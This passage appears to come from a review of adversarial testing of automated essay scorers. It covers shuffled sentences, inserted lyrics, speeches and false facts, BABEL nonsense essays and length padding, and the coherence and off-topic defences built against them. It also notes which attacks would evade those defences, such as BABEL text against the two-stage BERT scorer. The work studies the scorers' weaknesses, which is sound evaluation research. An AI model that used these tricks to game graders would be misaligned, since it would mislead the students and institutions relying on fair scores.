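Deleting a sentence makes an answer worse only if the sentence contributed something useful. The average answer to ASAP question 4 has about four sentences, so a 25% cut removes one. If that sentence contained the only evidence, the score should drop sharply. If it was a digression or a mistake, the answer may be better without it, and a higher score may be right. Some survey participants who raised scores after a deletion said the shorter version was more appropriate.

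Added text can also improve an answer. A Wikipedia sentence on the topic may supply a relevant fact the student left out, and some participants who raised scores in that test thought the added text improved the transitions. The toolkit's test that adds sentences from the reading passage is especially doubtful, because four of the ASAP questions ask for a response to a text, and a quotation from the passage may be the evidence a rater is looking for. The survey didn't cover this test.

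Walsh and Ivan encountered the same difficulty when they added a stock sentence promising a respectful and non-judgmental approach. The average score rose from 3.11 to 3.28. They chose the sentence as an example of the phrases students memorise, but acknowledge that it has some relevant content. The rise could reflect a small weakness in the scorer or fair credit for a sensible, if unoriginal, remark.

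Narrower edits make the right score easier to state. In *Inside the Scorer*, a language model rewrites an essay to fit the official description of weak grammar, and that description also suggests roughly what the grammar mark should be. But these edits can still change more than intended. In one example, the version with damaged spelling also lost the capital letters at the start of its sentences, so a slight change in another mark might have been justified.

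For broader edits, an average label will be wrong for some answers, so the most reliable solution is to have people score each edited answer individually. Farag and colleagues mention an earlier public dataset in which a human expert graded well-written texts and their shuffled versions, but it has only 12 texts.

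## Shuffled sentences and models of coherence

A shuffled essay has the same words, length and grammar as the original, so any change in its score must come from the order of the sentences. Students have no reason to shuffle their own essays, but a student who has memorised a stock of good sentences might write them down in no sensible order, and a scorer that ignored order would still give the essay a high score.

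### Why an average hides the order

The recurrent scorer by Taghipour and Ng averages the LSTM's states over all $T$ word positions and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. With $h_t$ for the state after word $t$, and $w$ and $b$ for learned weights, the score is

$$\hat{y} = \text{sigmoid}\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t + b\right)$$

Each word position therefore contributes $w \cdot h_t$, and the network averages these contributions, so their order doesn't matter. If each state depended only on its own word, even shuffling the individual words would leave the score unchanged.

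An LSTM's state also depends on the words before it, so sentence order can affect the score. But shuffling whole sentences preserves most of each word's recent context. The last word of a 20-word sentence still follows the same 19 words. Shuffling mainly changes the states near the start of each sentence, and the effect usually fades over the following words. An LSTM could learn to carry information across many sentences, but this would do little to improve its scoring of ordinary essays, because well-ordered essays usually have other good qualities that are easier to detect.

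### The test by Farag and colleagues

Farag and colleagues tested this kind of scorer in 2018. They selected 2,081 high-scoring ASAP essays, assumed they were coherent, and shuffled each one's sentences ten times. They then measured how often the scorer ranked an original above a shuffled essay, comparing each original with its own ten shuffled versions (pairwise ranking accuracy, or PRA) and with all the shuffled essays in the test data (total pairwise ranking accuracy, or TPRA). Guessing would give about 0.5 on either measure.

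The recurrent scorer reached a PRA of 0.430 and a TPRA of 0.473. On ordinary essays it had a QWK of 0.739, the highest in the study, yet it ranked an original above its shuffled version less than half the time. It may have slightly preferred the shuffled essays, or ties may have brought the figures below 0.5, since a tie is not a correct ranking. The paper doesn't explain how it counts ties.

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the score difference. A scorer that gave every original 8.01 and every shuffled version 8.00 would have a perfect PRA, even though the penalty would be too small for students to notice. TPRA is closer to an exam, where the scorer receives only one version of each essay and must rank it against other people's work.

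### A separate score for coherence

To make a scorer respond to sentence order, Farag and colleagues added a second network that estimates whether neighbouring sentences belong together. An LSTM processes each sentence separately, and its state after the last word is the sentence's vector, $h^{snt}$. The network then processes overlapping windows of three sentences (1 to 3, 2 to 4, and so on), so a text of $N$ sentences has $T = N - 2$ windows.

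For each window, the network joins the three vectors end to end, applies learned weights $W$ and $V$, and produces a number between 0 and 1:

$$h_j = \tanh\left([h^{snt}_j; h^{snt}_{j+1}; h^{snt}_{j+2}] * W\right), \qquad \hat{y}_j = \text{sigmoid}(h_j \cdot V)$$

Unlike averaging, joining the vectors preserves their order, because each place in the window has its own weights. Swapping two sentences can therefore change the result. The coherence score of the whole text is the average over its windows:

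$$\hat{y}^{coh} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\hat{y}_j$$

An earlier coherence model for news articles multiplied the window scores instead. One badly misjudged window can then ruin the score of the whole text, and longer texts score lower even without such a mistake. If every window scores 0.95, the average is 0.95 at any length, but the product is 0.40 for an essay of 20 sentences and 0.18 for one of 35.

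Farag and colleagues first trained the coherence network alone, with a target of 1 for windows from original essays and 0 for windows from shuffled ones. It reached a PRA of 0.946 but a TPRA of only 0.689. It usually scored an original essay above a shuffled version of the same essay, but its scores were much less comparable between different essays. Multiplying the window scores left PRA almost unchanged at 0.948 and reduced TPRA to 0.620. Differences in length probably explain much of this, because shuffling an essay doesn't change its length, while different essays vary in length.

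They then trained the coherence network together with the recurrent essay scorer. The two share word vectors but produce separate scores. For ordinary essays, the target for both scores is the human score. For shuffled essays, the essay target is still the original human score, but the coherence target is zero. They included only four of the ten shuffled versions of each selected essay in the training data, because using all ten had worsened the scoring of ordinary essays in early experiments.

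The system flags an essay when its essay score exceeds its coherence score by more than a threshold. The threshold is the average gap between the two scores over the $M$ shuffled essays in the data set aside for tuning:

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\hat{y}^{esy}_i - \hat{y}^{coh}_i\right)$$

A flagged essay gets a final score of zero, and any other essay keeps its essay score. The table gives the averages over the eight ASAP questions.

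| Model | QWK on ordinary essays | PRA | TPRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent essay scorer | 0.739 | 0.430 | 0.473 |
| Entity grid | – | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Coherence network, average of windows | – | 0.946 | 0.689 |
| Coherence network, product of windows | – | 0.948 | 0.620 |
| Both networks trained separately, vectors combined afterwards | 0.719 | 0.614 | 0.567 |
| Joint training without shared word vectors | 0.720 | 0.741 | 0.753 |
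| Joint training with shared word vectors | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.777 |

The entity grid is an older, non-neural method that tracks the people and things a text mentions and their grammatical roles from one sentence to the next. Its TPRA was slightly higher than that of the coherence network alone. Joint training gave the best TPRA. It lowered performance on ordinary scoring from 0.739 to 0.724, but the drop was not statistically significant.

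### What the flag catches

The paper doesn't report how many shuffled essays the joint system flagged, but the system's PRA allows a rough estimate. A flagged essay scores zero and so ranks below its original. If the system ranks the remaining pairs correctly half the time, it needs to flag about 54% of the shuffled essays to reach a PRA of 0.770. This is close to what the threshold should produce, since the threshold is the average gap and roughly half of the shuffled essays would exceed it. A lower threshold would catch more shuffled essays but also cause more false alarms.

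The system raised few false alarms, flagging 0.382% of the ordinary ASAP essays, or about 50 out of 12,976. Without shared word vectors, the rate rose to 1%, and the system was biased towards flagging long essays. Even the lower rate is a problem if nobody checks the flags, since about four honest students in a thousand would get zero.

The formula also prevents the system from catching shuffled essays with low or middling scores. The coherence score can't go below zero, so the gap can never be larger than the essay score itself. Suppose the shuffled essays used for tuning have an average essay score of 0.85 and an average coherence score of 0.10. The threshold is then 0.75, and an essay with a score of 0.6 will never be flagged, however badly it is shuffled. The experiment couldn't reveal this weakness because all of its shuffled essays came from high-scoring originals. The weakness matters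 less for an exam if the main worry is undeserved top marks, but the flag is not a general test of coherence.

### Coherence as one input among several

Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning*, dispensed with the threshold and let a second model decide how much the coherence score should count. In the first stage, BERT turns each sentence into a vector. LSTMs then process these vectors in order and produce three scores between 0 and 1: a semantic score, which is an ordinary prediction of the human score, a coherence score, and a score for relevance to the question. In the second stage, XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, computes the final score from these three and a set of hand-designed features:

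$$O_e = \text{XGBoost}([H; S_e; C_e; P_e])$$

Here $H$ stands for the hand-designed features, such as length, vocabulary size and the number of grammar errors, and $S_e$, $C_e$ and $P_e$ are the semantic, coherence and relevance scores.

The LSTMs use only their last state, with no averaging. This worked badly for the plain recurrent network that Tay and colleagues tested. But an LSTM that reads one vector per sentence needs only about 20 steps for a 400-word essay, so its last state is much more likely to retain information from the whole essay.

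The researchers trained the coherence score by adding a newly shuffled copy of every essay in each batch, with a target of zero. The coherence model needed 120 passes through the training data, compared with 3 for the relevance model. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the huge number of possible sentence orders.

For the test, they added a shuffled copy of every ASAP essay, set the copy's correct score to zero, and calculated the average QWK on the originals and copies together.

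| Model | QWK with shuffled essays mixed in |
|---|---|
| Semantic score alone | 0.119 |
| Hand-designed features alone | 0.128 |
| Full two-stage model | 0.651 |

These figures measure agreement, so 0.651 does not mean that the model detected 65% of the shuffled essays. As a benchmark, suppose the original essays average 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2. A scorer that agreed with the human raters with a QWK of 0.73 on the originals and gave every shuffled copy the same score as its original would get a QWK of about 0.12 on the mixture. The semantic score had a QWK of 0.730 on ordinary essays and 0.119 on the mixture, so it behaved much like a scorer that ignores sentence order.

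The hand-designed features support this reading. They barely change when whole sentences are reordered, and they did slightly better than the semantic score. The semantic model's LSTM could have used sentence order, since its last state depends on the sequence, but apparently it had not learned to. Replacing the average with a design that preserves order is therefore not enough unless the training data also make order useful for predicting scores.

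The target score of zero strongly affects these results. In the same example, a scorer that graded the originals perfectly and deducted a quarter of the marks from every shuffled copy, about what people deducted in the toolkit's survey, would get a QWK of only 0.43. The full model got 0.651 because it was trained to apply the severe penalty that the test rewards. It scored more than 82% of the shuffled and off-topic essays, taken together, below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffled essays probably made up most of the rest, as they were harder to detect.

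It is not known whether this defence makes the scoring of ordinary essays less accurate. Liu and colleagues report a QWK of 0.773 on the original essays, above all their baselines, but they removed the coherence and relevance scores from the model for that test, so the result is for a version without the defence. Farag and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they tested the same defended system on both kinds of essay.

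### SkipFlow, memory networks and transformers

In 2021, Singla and colleagues shuffled the sentences in 100 essays per ASAP question and scored the results with three other neural scorers. Scores changed by 10% for SkipFlow, as mentioned earlier, 2% for the memory network, and 3% for a BERT scorer. Almost half of the scores that changed went up. These percentages are probably average sizes of change regardless of direction, since rises and falls would mostly cancel out in a net change.

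SkipFlow's scores changed the most, probably because shuffling puts different text at the points where the model compares its LSTM's states. But its training data contained no examples of bad order, so its coherence features can change with sentence order without indicating whether the new order is better or worse. A 10% change in no consistent direction is arguably worse than no change, because it adds noise to the score without penalising incoherence.

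In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), shuffling all the sentences in one essay left its scores unchanged, at 28 out of 30 from SkipFlow and 22 from the memory network. For another essay, Singla and colleagues kept only the 40% of words that mattered most to each scorer and put them in random order. SkipFlow's score rose from 25 to 26 out of 30, the memory network's fell from 16 to 15, and BERT's rose from 4 to 5. They conclude from such tests, and from their analysis of which words affect the score, that the scorers treat an essay largely as an unordered collection of words.

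BERT's weak reaction to shuffling is more surprising than an averaging LSTM's, because a transformer's input includes the position of every piece of text. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, tested newer transformer scorers with a better set of comparisons. They trained BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on two collections of essays by learners of English, one of 12,100 TOEFL essays and the other of 6,482 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. They shuffled sentences within each paragraph in one test and across the whole essay in another.

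The TOEFL essays were rated only low, medium or high, so a small change in a model's probabilities could leave its predicted rating the same. To detect such changes, the researchers assigned the ratings values of 1, 3 and 5 and averaged them, weighted by the model's probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 produce a score of 4.0. If they shift to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the score falls to 3.8, although "high" remains the most likely rating.

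They also corrected errors, introduced new ones, and made the language simpler or more complex. The transformer scorers could distinguish these changes but struggled with the logical structure and coherence of the essays. The scorers therefore respond to some edits, but they are much more sensitive to the quality of individual sentences than to how those sentences are arranged. General language models that graded the essays from instructions were more sensitive to organisation.

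### The toolkit's conflicting result

The averaging LSTM did far better in the toolkit's tests, published in *Calling Out Bluff*, than in the 2018 study. The paper's text combines the results for shuffling, broken grammar and synonym replacement. Across these three tests, EASE, SkipFlow and the memory network raised the scores of more than half of the damaged answers. The LSTM lowered the scores of 89% of them, by a mean of 23% of the score range. The paper also reports that the LSTM scored most of the shuffled answers lower than those with synonyms substituted, which suggests that shuffling had a substantial effect.

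That result is hard to reconcile with a PRA of 0.430 for the same type of network, or with the arithmetic of averaging. The toolkit included answers of all qualities, while Farag and colleagues used only high-scoring essays, but that difference doesn't explain why the LSTM would respond strongly to order. The LSTM reacted almost identically to every kind of damage. It also lowered the scores of 91.4% of the answers with added text and 91.5% of those with deletions, with mean falls of 27% and 26%. The testers may have processed the original and damaged answers differently, which could produce such uniform drops, although nothing in the toolkit paper confirms this. A control edit would have helped to test that explanation. Until someone repeats the test with one, the 2018 result is the better guide to how an averaging LSTM treats shuffled essays, because it isolates shuffling and is consistent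 with how the network works.

### Bad order in real essays

Random shuffling damages an essay much more obviously than most disorganised students do. Shuffling 20 sentences preserves, on average, only about one of the 19 original links between neighbouring sentences. A pronoun may come before the name it refers to, and "in conclusion" may appear in the second line. Such breaks are easy to find. Singla and colleagues used a language model to detect unusual text and caught 98% to 100% of the shuffled essays on three questions, though some of these may have had shuffled words as well as sentences.

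A real essay with poor organisation often reads smoothly from one sentence to the next. Its writer may state the conclusion before the evidence, return to a point already made, or put the paragraphs in an order that weakens the argument. A network that examines three sentences at a time can't detect most of this. For example, an essay with four paragraphs of five sentences each has 18 three-sentence windows, 12 of which lie entirely within one paragraph. Reversing the order of the paragraphs leaves the scores of those 12 windows unchanged. The other six cross a paragraph boundary, where a change of subject is normal, so the coherence score may hardly change even if the argument is now out of order.

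None of the experiments above tests the defences on essays of this kind. A high PRA is evidence that a model can recognise randomly shuffled sentences, which is a narrower skill than judging organisation. To test the broader skill, researchers would need essays that read smoothly from sentence to sentence but are badly organised, with coherence scores from human raters.

Farag and colleagues shuffled 2,081 essays, of which 1,276 were answers to ASAP questions 3 to 6. Answers to these questions average between four and eight sentences. High-scoring answers are probably longer than average, but some will still be very short. A four-sentence answer has only two windows, so one misjudged window can change its coherence score by half the scale. A three-sentence answer has one window and only five other possible orders, so ten shuffled versions must include repeats.

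Order may also matter less in a short answer. If a student makes a claim and supports it with three details from a reading passage, the details may work equally well in any order. A human rater might deduct little or nothing after a shuffle, whereas both defences treat the shuffled answer as worthless. Reporting results for short and long answers separately would show whether a coherence model detects disorder or only penalises any departure from the student's original order.

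Some newer work models coherence without relying on shuffled essays. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) describes a 2021 scorer by Ma and colleagues that represents an essay's structure as a layered graph, which could in principle capture relations between distant parts of the text. But if such a scorer learns only from overall human scores, it may share SkipFlow's weakness and respond to structure without learning which structures are good. *Enhancing Essay Cohesion Assessment* (2025) takes a more direct approach, training a network on BERT's vectors to estimate a separate score for cohesion, meaning how well the parts of a text connect. Cohesion scores can distinguish degrees of quality in real student essays, whereas assigning zero to every shuffled essay treats all disorder as equally bad.

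## Off-topic, false and meaningless text added to essays

Unlike shuffling, additions insert new text among the student's own sentences. Students sometimes try this. Singla and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report about students in West Bengal who wrote film song lyrics in their exam papers.

### What each addition is meant to test

In their toolkit, Kabra and colleagues tried eight ways of adding text to an answer. One repeats sentences from the answer, which mainly makes it longer. The other seven add text from outside the answer.

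| Added text | Source | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences on the topic | Articles matched to key phrases in the question | Whether topical sentences earn credit when they don't serve the student's argument |
| Wikipedia sentences off the topic | Articles that don't match the question | Whether irrelevant padding costs marks |
| Song lyrics | 58,000 English songs of many genres | Whether an obvious misfit costs marks |
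| Speeches | Eight speeches by leaders such as Barack Obama and Queen Elizabeth II | Whether a formal, learned style earns credit without relevance |
| Sentences from the reading passage | Random sentences from the text that the question is about | Whether keywords alone earn credit |
| True facts | A list of well-known facts | Whether accurate but irrelevant statements cost marks |
| False statements | A website's list of false facts, which the testers checked by hand | Whether false claims cost marks |

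The altered answers can look absurd to a human reader. In one, a student's story about waiting for a first puppy is followed directly by lines about lawful immigrants and equal rights. In another, a sentence about the economists David Ricardo, James Mill and Thomas Malthus appears in an answer about the comforting mood of a memoir.

Copying from the reading passage is less absurd, and it is harder to judge because honest students copy too. Singla and colleagues note that candidates often begin or end an answer by repeating part of the question, and that the rubrics allow it. Copying is also a form of keyword stuffing, because it adds the names and terms that good answers contain. EASE even measures overlap with the wording of the question.

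### How four scorers reacted

EASE scored about 80% of the answers higher after text was added to them. These scores rose by an average of 12% of the score range, while the scores that fell dropped by an average of 6% of the range. If no score stayed the same, the average answer gained about 8% of the range, or 5 points on question 8, which is scored from 0 to 60.

SkipFlow's scores changed little in either direction, with a mean rise of 8.7% and a mean fall of 6.9%. The memory network raised about half of the scores, by an average of about 30% of the range. The averaging LSTM lowered 91% of the scores, by an average of 27% of the range.

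Kabra and colleagues call EASE and SkipFlow overstable because their scores moved so little. The term fits SkipFlow better, because the foreign text did change EASE's scores, in the wrong direction in four cases out of five.

The toolkit's developers also expected lyrics, speeches and off-topic Wikipedia sentences to lower scores more than relevant additions did. They found no such difference and concluded that the scorers don't check relevance. That is probably right, but the people they surveyed didn't make the expected distinction either, if the doubtful figure for on-topic Wikipedia sentences is correct.

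The paper's claim that all the models are overstable is too strong. Its broadest claim is that unrelated text making up as much as 25% of an answer doesn't lower the models' scores, and on average raises them. This describes EASE well, but the LSTM's average deduction was over a quarter of the score range.

### Does the LSTM detect damage?

The LSTM lowered scores just as uniformly after deletions and modifications, so its deductions may not be reactions to the foreign text.

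The toolkit's experiment with different amounts of damage strengthens that doubt. When the testers changed 25% of the answer instead of 5%, the mean drop in score grew by only about a third. A scorer that detected foreign text should react much more strongly to five times as much of it. However, that increase is averaged over all five scorers, and the LSTM's drop may have grown more.

The LSTM also scored meaningless essays too high, giving those generated by the BABEL program an average of 45% of the score range. It could detect a few stray sentences in a sound answer, so it should have scored a whole page of nonsense near the bottom of the scale.

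EASE shows the reverse pattern. It raised about 82% of the scores across all the toolkit's tests, including 83% of those for answers with broken grammar. Added length can't explain the grammar result, because that test rewrites sentences without adding any.

If the testers prepared the original and altered answers differently, that could explain both EASE's uniform score increases and the LSTM's uniform deductions. In that case, the results overstate how readily EASE rewards the alterations and how well the LSTM detects them.

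### True facts and false facts

EASE and the memory network raised the scores of around half of the answers with added false statements. Kabra and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to penalise falsehood. But EASE raised the scores of about 80% of answers with added text overall, so false statements raised its scores less often than added text did in general.

All five scorers gave somewhat higher scores to answers with true facts than to answers with false ones. The toolkit paper suggests that most of the models benefited from contextual word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words that vary with the surrounding text. This can't explain the result for every scorer, because EASE relies on hand-designed measurements and SkipFlow uses GloVe vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context.

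A simpler explanation is that the true and false statements came from different lists. They probably differed in subject, vocabulary and sentence length, and any of these could affect the score even if the model cannot detect whether a statement is true. A better-controlled test would insert pairs of sentences that differ only in truth, such as "the world is round" and "the world is flat".

Singla and colleagues used the second of these sentences in their best-known example. Adding this false statement to the beginning of one essay changed its scores out of 30 as follows.

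| Scorer | Original essay | With "the world is flat" added |
|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | 24 | 25 |
| Memory network | 18 | 18 |
| BERT | 21 | 22 |

No scorer deducted points, which is a clear failure if the essay deserved a lower score. The one-point rises are much weaker evidence that false statements earn credit, because they amount to 3% of the range and nobody checked whether a true sentence in the same place would have had the same effect. The sentence's position probably matters too. SkipFlow's score depended almost entirely on the first 30% of the essay, so the same sentence might have had no effect if placed at the end.

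*My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, the earlier version of the study, makes the bolder claim in its summary that adding false facts increases the score. That is true of two of the three scorers in this example, but as a general rule it conflicts with the toolkit's results, where false statements raised only about half of the memory network's scores.

None of these scorers was trained to check facts, because an overall score doesn't identify which statements are false. Singla and colleagues contrast their results with other researchers' evidence of common-sense knowledge in BERT. BERT may well contain information about the shape of the earth, but a scorer built on it will use that information only if it helps predict the scores of school essays. It rarely would, because few students in grades 7 to 10 lose marks for such errors.

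### Whole essays on the wrong topic

An essay that answers a different question is the extreme case of irrelevant text. Liu and colleagues mixed the essays on each ASAP question with an equal number from the other questions and set the correct score for the off-topic essays at zero. The QWK of their neural semantic score fell from 0.730 on ordinary essays to 0.169 on the mixture, and that of a model using only hand-designed features fell from 0.718 to 0.178.

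The neural scorer's input includes the essay's words, so it could in principle have used the topic. But its training essays all answered the right question, so there were no examples to teach it that a well-written essay about something else should score zero.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate relevance score. An LSTM processes the sentences of the question followed by those of the essay, and is trained to output zero when the essay was written for a different question. With the relevance and coherence scores included, QWK on the mixture rose to 0.883. This figure probably overstates the model's performance, because the off-topic essays in training and testing came from the same few questions. The network may have learned to recognise those topics without comparing the essay with the question.

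Das, Vadi and Yadav (2024), in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection*, avoided this problem by using different questions for training and testing. For each ASAP question, they took off-topic training essays from three other questions and off-topic test essays from the remaining four. They measured detection by F1, which is high only when a detector catches most off-topic essays and raises few false alarms. A BERT scorer trained to give off-topic essays a zero averaged an F1 of only 0.54, ranging from 0.20 on question 7 to 0.94 on question 6. A version with a separate output for the topic averaged 0.82. Liu and colleagues also used a separate output, so their model may carry over to new topics reasonably well, but their experiment couldn't show this.

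Das and colleagues propose a method that needs no off-topic examples. It flags essays whose internal representations in the network lie far from those of the training essays, and it achieved an average F1 of 0.89. Its results on altered ASAP answers show which kinds of foreign text are hardest to detect.

| Altered answer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole essay generated by BABEL | 0.997 |
| Body replaced with off-topic text, first and last sentences kept | 0.914 |
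| Sentences from speeches added | 0.752 |

A genuine answer with some added sentences still resembles the training essays in many ways, which would explain why added speech sentences were the hardest to detect. But Das and colleagues report particular difficulty with answers that contained very many speech sentences, even though more added text should make detection easier.

Newer scorers can do better on mismatched answers. The scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested in 2026, for example, heavily penalised answers written for a question about a different skill. It uses separate features for each skill, so an answer about the wrong skill contains little that can earn credit. Walsh and Ivan expected a smaller penalty for a mismatch within the same skill, because the scorer uses the same features for both answers.

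### BABEL essays

Les Perelman's BABEL program generates a meaningless essay from three keywords. For ASAP question 8, the toolkit's testers entered "laughter", "benefits" and "relationship". The resulting essay includes the claim that "weirdo constitutes both a contentiously authentication and an irascible disenfranchisement". According to Kabra and colleagues, Perelman showed in 2014 that ETS's e-rater consistently gave such essays 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 6.

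The toolkit's results varied widely across the five scorers. The table gives the average scores on four of the questions. The last column gives the average over all eight questions as a percentage of the score range, where 0% is the lowest possible score.

| Scorer | Question 1 (2–12) | Question 3 (0–3) | Question 6 (0–4) | Question 8 (0–60) | Share of range, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
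| BERT | 10.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 53.0 | 92% |
| Memory network | 8.4 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 40.1 | 81% |
| EASE | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 43.1 | 65% |
| Averaging LSTM | 7.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 33.9 | 45% |
| SkipFlow | 6.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 21.9 | 34% |

In Kabra and colleagues' results, BERT and the memory network gave these meaningless essays at least 60% of the scoring range on all eight questions. EASE did so on seven, and the LSTM and SkipFlow on none. These results don't support the paper's statement that almost all the models gave at least 60%, but even a third of the range is far too much for a meaningless essay.

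BERT's result is the most troubling because the toolkit's BERT scorer follows Liu and colleagues' two-stage design, which they built to resist adversarial essays. Kabra and colleagues don't make clear whether the coherence and relevance scores were active in their tests. If they were, a defence trained on shuffled and off-topic essays failed completely against another kind of nonsense. BABEL essays would be well suited to getting past that defence, since they use keywords from the question and keep their sentences in the original order.

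The memory network gave BABEL essays an average of 99% of the score range on questions 3 to 6, where real answers are short, and 63% on the other questions. If the BABEL essays were much longer than real answers to questions 3 to 6, length may account for much of the difference.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), researchers at ETS, expected that automated scorers might give BABEL essays unfairly high scores, and they developed a way for e-rater to flag them. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman replies that this solves a problem that doesn't exist, because students couldn't use BABEL to write their essays. He built it for research, to show that scoring engines rely on numerical stand-ins for good writing, which a student could insert into any essay, however incoherent.

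Perelman is right that flagging his program's output doesn't make the underlying scores more valid, but a flag could still be useful if it also catches nonsense that people write. When Singla and colleagues asked 20 test-takers and three experts to fool a testing company's scorer, their attempts included meaningless text like BABEL's. The participants had already seen the researchers' own tests, so their attempts are evidence that people can produce such text, but provide little evidence of how often they would think of it themselves.

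### Rare words may not be the reason

BABEL essays are full of obscure words, and Kabra and colleagues take the essays' high scores as a strong sign that such words raise the scores models give. Singla and colleagues found evidence against this by dividing an essay's score among its words, so that each word has a positive or negative share. In BABEL essays, rare words such as "forbearance", "legerdemain" and "propinquity" had negative shares, while more common words such as "establishment", "celebration" and "demonstration" had positive ones.

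These findings are compatible because an essay can score well despite its obscure words if the common words around them contribute enough. BABEL essays also have perfect spelling, which few ASAP essays have. The word-by-word analysis is better evidence about vocabulary than the total score, which combines all these influences.

SkipFlow's negative shares may come from its small vocabulary. It knows only 4,000 words, so it probably replaces "legerdemain" with the same placeholder as any other unknown word. In school essays, many unknown words are likely to be misspellings, which tend to be more common in low-scoring essays. SkipFlow could therefore penalise an advanced word as if it were misspelled, which would help explain why it gave BABEL essays the lowest scores of the five models. BERT breaks unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so its negative shares need another explanation.

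Singla and colleagues analysed SkipFlow, the memory network and BERT, so their result doesn't refute the older complaint that feature-based engines such as e-rater favour difficult vocabulary. They also found that many of the short word sequences with the largest effect on neural scores contain archaic or rare words. It would therefore be wrong to say that rare words always lower scores or always raise them.

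### The older engine against the neural scorers

On ordinary essays, neural scorers usually agree with human raters more closely than EASE does, but not always. In the results that Liu and colleagues collected, one version of EASE reached a QWK of 0.617 on question 8, against 0.598 for an LSTM.

The neural scorers' clearest advantage over EASE under attack is in handling broken grammar. EASE raised 83% of the scores after the testers broke the grammar. The average over all five scorers was 36%, which implies an average of about 24% for the four neural scorers. They can learn typical word sequences from the essays, whereas EASE depends on features its developers chose.

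The neural models' advantage over EASE is much less certain with added text. The LSTM did far better than EASE if the added text caused its score deductions. SkipFlow's scores changed less than EASE's but didn't reliably fall. The memory network was arguably worse than either, because its scores changed a lot in no consistent direction. A student who inserted song lyrics would have had a roughly even chance of gaining or losing a substantial part of the mark under that model.

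When the whole essay was off-topic, the neural semantic score and the hand-designed features failed almost equally. On the meaningless BABEL essays, the LSTM and SkipFlow did better than EASE, while the memory network and BERT did worse. Agreement with human raters on ordinary essays did not predict these results. The memory network and the two-stage BERT model had the highest published QWK on ordinary essays, at 0.78 and 0.773, but gave the BABEL essays the highest scores.

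## Essay length, padding and deletion

Longer essays usually get higher scores. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, found that the correlation between length and human score averaged 0.70 across the ASAP questions and was 0.59 for TOEFL exam essays, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports a similar correlation of 0.71 for ASAP 2.0, a later collection of 24,728 persuasive essays by American students.

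*Automatic Text Scoring Using Neural Networks* (2016) found a correlation of only 0.3 between essay length and score on its test set and concluded that length had no strong effect. The correlation may be low because it pools questions with different score ranges. For example, answers to ASAP question 2 are about twice as long as answers to question 7 but are scored out of 6 rather than 30. Pooling such questions can hide a strong relationship between length and score within each one.

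*How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,199 ASAP essays by length alone. For each question, the shortest essay got the lowest score, the longest got the highest, and the others were placed between them in proportion to their length. The average QWK between these scores and human scores was 0.523, compared with 0.769 between the two human raters. A formula fitted to human scores would probably do better, because under this rule one exceptionally long essay pushes the others down the scale.

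### Why people give long essays higher scores

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, describe two explanations for the link between essay length and scores. Writers may need space to develop an argument, in which case length is a reasonable sign of quality. Alternatively, length itself may impress raters, which would be a bias.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* found that longer ASAP essays contain more claims, premises and other parts of an argument, as counted by a trained model. Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite a study of primary school writing in which length correlated at 0.62 with overall quality but at only 0.09 with correct grammar and spelling. If length itself had impressed the raters, they would probably have given longer texts higher marks for grammar and spelling too.

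Fleckenstein and colleagues looked for bias in the scoring of 2,389 TOEFL essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. Length helped predict the trained raters' scores even after the researchers accounted for the students' English proficiency. This doesn't prove bias, because two students with equally good English may develop their ideas to different degrees.

Eighty-four trainee teachers then scored essays selected so that length was unrelated to the professional raters' scores. The trainees tended to give length less weight than the professionals did. Whether a machine appears to over-reward or under-reward length could therefore depend on which group of markers it is compared with.

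A scoring model can learn the relationship between essay length and human scores, whatever its cause. Early feature-based engines relied on it heavily. According to *Beyond Essay Length* (2004), the 1999 version of e-rater explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what length alone predicted, though the 2001 version did significantly better.

### Length inside a recurrent scorer

The averaging LSTM has no direct measure of length, because it divides the sum of its states by the number of words. Jeon and Strube built a similar scorer with a GRU, a simpler kind of recurrent network, and changed only the divisor. They replaced the essay's own length $T$ with the average length $\bar{T}$ of all essays on the question:

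$$\frac{1}{\bar{T}}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t = \frac{T}{\bar{T}} \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right)$$

The right-hand side is the usual average multiplied by the essay's relative length, so an essay twice as long as average has its vector doubled. This change raised the average QWK on ASAP from 0.736 to 0.766, a score about the same as those of more elaborate neural scorers of the time. On TOEFL essays, where length and score are less closely related, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 64.0%.

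Jeon and Strube take this as evidence that earlier neural scorers may also have benefited from the link between length and score in ASAP. But about 70% of the total gain came from question 8, where QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706. That is the only ASAP question on which they found a rather low correlation between length and score, so the new divisor may have helped there for some other reason. The divisor also made almost no difference to a scorer built on XLNet, a pre-trained transformer, whose QWK went from 0.766 to 0.767.

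As a remedy, they added a comparison of content. They grouped the scored essays into low, middle and high levels, and measured how far the word frequencies $q$ of a new essay differed from the frequencies $p_{lvl}$ at each level:

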